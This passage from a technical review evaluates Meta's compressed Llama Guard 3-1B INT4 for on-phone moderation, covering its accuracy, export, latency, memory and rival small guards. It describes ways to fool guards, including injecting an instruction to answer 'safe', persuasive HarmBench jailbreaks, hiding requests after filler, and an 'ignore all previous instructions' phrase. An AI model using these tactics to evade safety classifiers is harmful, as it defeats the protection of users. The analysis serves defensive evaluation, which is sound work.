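The 1B model was wrong and the 8B model right on 86 examples, about 5% of the dataset. In one of them, a user asks for the quickest way to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*, and the chatbot suggests hiding it in a closet, a dumpster or a body of water. The 8B model correctly accepted this answer, but the 1B model flagged it. Using the 8B model's classifications for only those 86 examples would raise the 1B model's F1 score to 0.810. That is well above the 8B model's own score, so the 1B model must also have been right on some examples that the 8B model got wrong.

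*Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (Shahin and Alsmadi, 2026) reports the opposite ranking. On 100 adversarial prompts, Llama Guard 3-1B flagged 76% and Llama Guard 3-8B only 33%, and Shahin and Alsmadi concluded that smaller specialized models are often better at security tasks. Their test cannot support that conclusion because they did not report false positives, and a program that labeled every prompt "unsafe" would have scored 100%. The ordinary Llama 3.2 1B, which is not trained as a guard, flagged 73%. They also replaced Meta's prompt format with the question "is this prompt safe or not?", and some of their attack types, such as loading unverified models, do not clearly fit Meta's hazard list.

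Even the 8B model can do poorly when the language and the policy are unfamiliar. Tan and colleagues measured an F1 score of 0.552 for it on RabakBench, a test in Singlish, Singapore's mix of English with Chinese, Malay and other languages. Fine-tuning it on local data raised the score to 0.898. Developers with a policy or an audience unlike Meta's would probably gain more from such fine-tuning than from choosing the larger model.

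### Weaknesses that Meta acknowledges

Fedorov and colleagues acknowledge that some hazard categories, such as elections, defamation and intellectual property, require current facts. The model card has no scores by category, so it is unclear how much worse the model does on these than on a category like violent crime.

The paper warns that adversarial input could defeat the model, but reports no test of this. The guard's prompt contains the message it is checking, so an attacker can write part of that message for the guard, such as an instruction to answer "safe".

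The closest evidence concerns attacks on chatbots rather than on the guard. Lee and colleagues found that, among the jailbreaks in HarmBench, those that wrapped a harmful request in persuasive arguments most often fooled Llama Guard 3-1B but not the 8B model. A well-known method that adds a computer-generated string of characters to the request caused fewer such errors, perhaps because the guard's training data contained many examples of it. If so, the 1B model may be weakest against attacks that appeared after its training. It is unknown whether pruning and four-bit storage made the INT4 model easier to fool.

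## Running it on a phone and its place in moderation

Meta trained the INT4 model in PyTorch, a Python framework. Phone apps don't normally run Python, so Meta used ExecuTorch to compile the network into a file that an app can load directly.

### From trained network to one file

PyTorch's *Exporting LLMs*, a guide to this conversion, uses Llama 3.2 1B as its example. The developer supplies the trained weights and a short file with the network's dimensions. For a model that will run on XNNPACK, the export tool first replaces the ordinary matrix multiplications with versions that use four-bit weights and eight-bit activations. PyTorch then traces the Python code and records its operations as a fixed graph that no longer needs Python, a step called graph capture. Finally, the tool assigns as much of the graph as it can to XNNPACK and saves the result as a single .pte file.

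In the guide's sample log, XNNPACK handles 2,588 operations and ExecuTorch's own routines handle the other 2,513. XNNPACK's share includes all 183 linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. Many of ExecuTorch's operations only reshape data or check its dimensions. The developer also sets the maximum prompt length during export, which for a guard model has to fit the policy as well as the conversation.

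A public copy of the release from Fedorov and colleagues contains the compiled file, a tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the model's dimensions, a sample prompt and the license documents. To run the model, an app gives ExecuTorch the locations of the compiled file and the tokenizer, then sends it a formatted prompt. PyTorch's *ExecuTorch Llama Android Demo App* does this in a few lines of code and lists Llama Guard 3 1B as a supported model. The demo app sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 by default, so the same message should get the same verdict each time.

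The release does not include a version that developers can train. The compiled file holds weights that Meta rounded to four bits, but quantization-aware training needs the unrounded weights. A developer can still edit the policy in the prompt, but fine-tuning on new examples would mean starting from Llama Guard 3-1B and repeating the pruning, quantization and export.

The compiled format makes outside testing inconvenient. ExecuTorch and XNNPACK also run on ordinary computers, so a researcher doesn't need a phone, but most evaluation software is designed to load a standard set of weights. Mozilla.ai's guardrail library, for example, supports three successors to Inan and colleagues' original model (Llama Guard 3-1B, 3-8B and 4) but does not list the INT4 model. That may be one reason outside researchers have tested only the uncompressed 1B model. The demo app's interface also returns text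 rather than probabilities, so a developer who wants a different cutoff for "unsafe" has to write lower-level code to read the scores.

### How long a check takes

The only published speed test is Meta's own. Fedorov and colleagues ran the model using only the CPU of a Motorola Razr, an Android phone, and measured at least 30 tokens per second and at most 2.5 seconds to the first token.

A "safe" verdict is two tokens long: the word and the marker that ends the answer. An "unsafe" verdict with one category has five, because it adds a line break, the letter "S" and a number. At 30 tokens per second, five tokens take 0.17 seconds. Nearly all of the delay therefore comes from reading the prompt. An app that checks both the user's prompt and the chatbot's response could add about 5 seconds to each exchange:

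2 × (2.5 + 0.17) ≈ 5.3 seconds

Fedorov and colleagues do not report how long their test prompt was, which makes the result hard to apply. The sample prompt in the release is 744 bytes, or roughly 180 tokens, which fits only the short names of the hazard categories. Using Meta's full descriptions, about 3,000 characters in total, would bring the prompt to roughly 750 tokens. If the Razr took 2.5 seconds on the short version, it would take about 10 on the long one, but if it took 2.5 seconds on the long version, it would take only about 0.6 on the short one.

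An app could save time by processing the policy once and storing the intermediate results. It would need one set for checking prompts and another for checking responses, because the word "User" or "Agent" comes before the policy and affects everything the network calculates after it. At 16 bits per number, the stored results take up about 24 KB per token, or 18 MB for a 750-token prompt.

Meta has not published the model's energy use either. At the rate Liu and colleagues estimate, reading a 180-token prompt would take about 18 joules. The iPhone battery in their example holds about 50,000 joules, so 100 checks would use less than 4% of it. The true figure is probably lower, because a model can process many prompt tokens each time it loads its weights from memory.

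### Choosing what to check and when

The guard can check both prompts and responses without an internet connection. Meta recommends its quantized 1B and 3B chat models for phones, tablets and smart glasses, and says they are fully compatible with Llama Guard 3. Small chatbots may particularly need a separate guard. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) cites studies in which compression introduced or worsened safety weaknesses in such models.

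A developer who can run only one check has a reason to check the prompt, because rejecting it early also saves the time needed to generate an answer. Zhou and colleagues built a safety system around a 4-billion-parameter chatbot and tested it on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. They screened inputs with pattern rules and a jailbreak classifier, not with Llama Guard. The full system let through one unsafe answer (0.25%), and removing the output checks made no difference. When the input checks were removed instead, the share rose to 6.75%, and the average time per request rose from 0.3 to 4.0 seconds because the chatbot had to answer many more requests.

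That test favors input checks because the harm was in the requests. Cases like the llama exchange, where the prompt is harmless, still need a response check. The time savings would also be much smaller on a phone where nearly all prompts are harmless.

To hide the delay, an app could start the chatbot while the guard is still checking the prompt, as long as the guard can stop it. In a test by Zhou and colleagues with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, the share of harmful requests that the system stopped fell from 81.5% to 54.0% when the input check recorded its rejections without enforcing them. On a phone, the guard and the chatbot would also have to share a processor, so running them together would save less time than on a server.

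Chat apps usually display an answer as the chatbot writes it, which makes it hard to check the answer before the user reads it. At 30 tokens per second, a 200-token answer takes about 7 seconds, and an app that held it back would keep the user waiting for those 7 seconds plus the time the check takes. If the app displays the answer immediately, the user may read something harmful before the app can remove it. Checking after each paragraph is a compromise, but it means running the guard several times. Some newer guards avoid this problem. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, mentions a version of the guard model Qwen3Guard that monitors responses token by token.

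Long messages are slow to check, but cutting them short is risky because an attacker can hide a harmful request after harmless filler. Astroware splits long text into overlapping sections and flags the whole message if any section is unsafe. With sections of 4,096 tokens that each start 2,048 tokens after the start of the previous one, a 10,000-token document needs about four passes, which would be slow on a phone like the Razr.

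The choice between short and full category descriptions also affects speed. Short names are probably enough for a developer who accepts Meta's policy, which the model learned in training. Full descriptions let the developer change what a category covers, for example to allow general health information in the specialized advice category, but they make the prompt about four times as long. Meta has not published separate accuracy figures for the two versions.

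An app can also send doubtful cases to a larger guard on a server, accepting the phone's verdict only when the probability of "unsafe" is very high or very low. Meta's *Moderations* documents a hosted service, based on Llama Guard, that could do the second check. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that using the 8B model for a small share of messages could help a lot. But they picked those messages knowing which verdicts were wrong, which an app would have to guess. The app would also be sending some of the user's most sensitive messages off the phone, so it should ask permission first.

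### Limits of a guard on the phone

The guard and Meta's quantized 1B chat model together need around 1.5 GB of memory. That breaks Liu and colleagues' 10% rule even on a 12 GB phone, but is well within Chen and colleagues' limit for newer phones. The guard also needs working memory, and Meta has not published the guard's peak memory use. Storing intermediate results for 8,000 tokens, the maximum for Meta's quantized chat models, would take about 200 MB more.

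Checking both prompts and responses increases false alarms. If the INT4 model's 8.4% false alarm rate in English held for prompts as well as responses, and the errors were independent, the guard would flag something in about 16% of harmless exchanges.

An app can make false alarms less annoying by doing something milder than blocking. When Zhou and colleagues' system detects a risk of self-harm, it can give the chatbot instructions for handling the conversation. An app could use Llama Guard's self-harm code, S11, in the same way.

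Updating a guard is slower on phones than on a server, where a company can replace it for everyone at once. Each user has to download about 440 MB, and some will put it off. Meanwhile, attackers can practice against the old version on their own devices. Developers can respond faster by changing the policy text or adding simple rules outside the model. In Zhou and colleagues' log, one such rule blocked a request for bomb-making instructions that began "ignore all previous instructions", with a recorded delay of 0 milliseconds.

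A phone's owner with enough technical skill can also modify the app to skip the guard, or install a chatbot that doesn't have one. A guard on the phone can protect users from harmful answers they did not want and discourage casual misuse, but it can't stop a determined person from misusing a model already on their device.

### Support and adoption in 2026

As of March 2026, Meta's documentation listed no newer guard model that would fit on a phone. Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, has 12 billion parameters and can also judge images that accompany a prompt. It needs a graphics processor, and even at four bits per weight it would take up 6 GB. Meta offers it as a replacement for Llama Guard 3-8B but says the 1B model "still holds value" for phones and similar devices.

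ExecuTorch remains in active use. *Clone ExecuTorch 1.4*, a tutorial from the chip designer Arm that was online in August 2026, uses Llama 3.2 1B. PyTorch's export guide covers the Llama 3.2 family but has no separate entry for Llama Guard. Developers should still check that the INT4 file, which Meta compiled in 2024, loads in the current version of ExecuTorch.

Llama Stack, a toolkit that began with Meta's models, now focuses on servers. An older Llama Stack library for Android can run models on the phone through ExecuTorch, but its known issues include switching between models, which is a serious problem for an app that needs both a chatbot and a guard.

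The project has since changed its name to OGX and now describes its product as a server that works with models from many companies. It is still under development. PyPI (2026), the main index of Python software, lists version 1.5.0 from October. OGX can still run Llama Guard, but fips-agents' *Configure Safety Shields*, a third-party guide, calls for a second graphics processor with at least 48 GB of memory.

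No company appears to have said publicly that it uses the INT4 model in a product. One copy of the model on Hugging Face had four downloads in a month, but this is weak evidence of low use because developers can also get the model from Meta, and companies don't always disclose which safety classifier they use.

### Newer small guards

Developers now have several alternatives. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes training much smaller classifiers on labels from Llama Guard 3-8B. Astroware's HaloGuard has a version with 0.8 billion parameters. *Shieldstral-1.0-3B*, from litert-community, is a phone version of a 3-billion-parameter guard from Mistral.

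Nobody appears to have compared these models with the INT4 model on the same messages and phone. The figures below come from different tests, so they do not show which model is best.

| Model | Size | Time per check | Detection | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT4 model | 438 MB | Up to 2.5 s to first token, Motorola Razr | F1 0.904 (English) | 8.4% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 66 million parameters | 0.024 s, desktop | 77% of harmful prompts caught | 10.3% |
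| Qwen2.5-0.5B classifier | 0.5 billion parameters | 0.13 s, desktop | 71% of harmful prompts caught | 3.8% |
| HaloGuard 0.8B | 0.8 billion parameters | Not published | Average F1 0.909 | 4.3% |
| Shieldstral 3B, four-bit | About 2,250 MB | 1.8 s, iPhone 17 Pro | F1 0.857 | About 27% |

Cruz Filho and colleagues trained the DistilBERT and Qwen classifiers. DistilBERT is fast because it reads only the message, without a policy, and scores all seven hazard categories in a single pass. Even on a phone ten times slower than the desktop computer in the test, it would take a quarter of a second. However, the developer has to retrain it to add a category. Its training and test data contained only English prompts, so it may not work well on responses or in other languages.

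The test for false alarms used 600 harmless prompts, many of which resembled harmful ones. Llama Guard 3-1B flagged 11.5% of them, about the same as DistilBERT and three times as many as the Qwen classifier. The Qwen classifier may be less accurate in practice, because the table gives its accuracy at full precision but its speed for an eight-bit version. The eight-bit version was worse at naming the right category, with an average F1 score of 0.467 instead of 0.503.

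HaloGuard's average is over seven public collections of prompts, on which Llama Guard 4 averaged 0.759. Astroware modeled its synthetic data on the training portions of some of these collections, which probably gave HaloGuard an advantage. Two of the seven, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, contain only harmful prompts, so their F1 scores do not account for false alarms. HaloGuard covers 46 languages but checks only prompts. At four bits per weight, it would be about 400 MB, close to the INT4 model's size, but Astroware has not published its accuracy at four bits or its speed on a phone.

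Shieldstral is the only one of the newer models here with published phone timings. It takes 1.8 seconds on a 95-token prompt, after a first run that takes 2.8 seconds. At the same reading speed, a 180-token prompt would take about 3.3 seconds. Loading the model takes another 5.2 seconds, and memory use peaks at 1.2 to 1.5 GB.

Developers can write Shieldstral's policy in plain language, but each run answers only one yes-or-no question. Checking 13 hazard categories separately would take more than 20 seconds. A single broad question is faster but does not identify the category. litert-community tested such a question on 100 safe and 100 unsafe messages. The model caught about 96 of the unsafe messages, but its precision of 0.78 means it also flagged about 27 safe ones. The compressed model agreed with the original on 98% of the messages, so four-bit storage was not the main cause of these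 errors.
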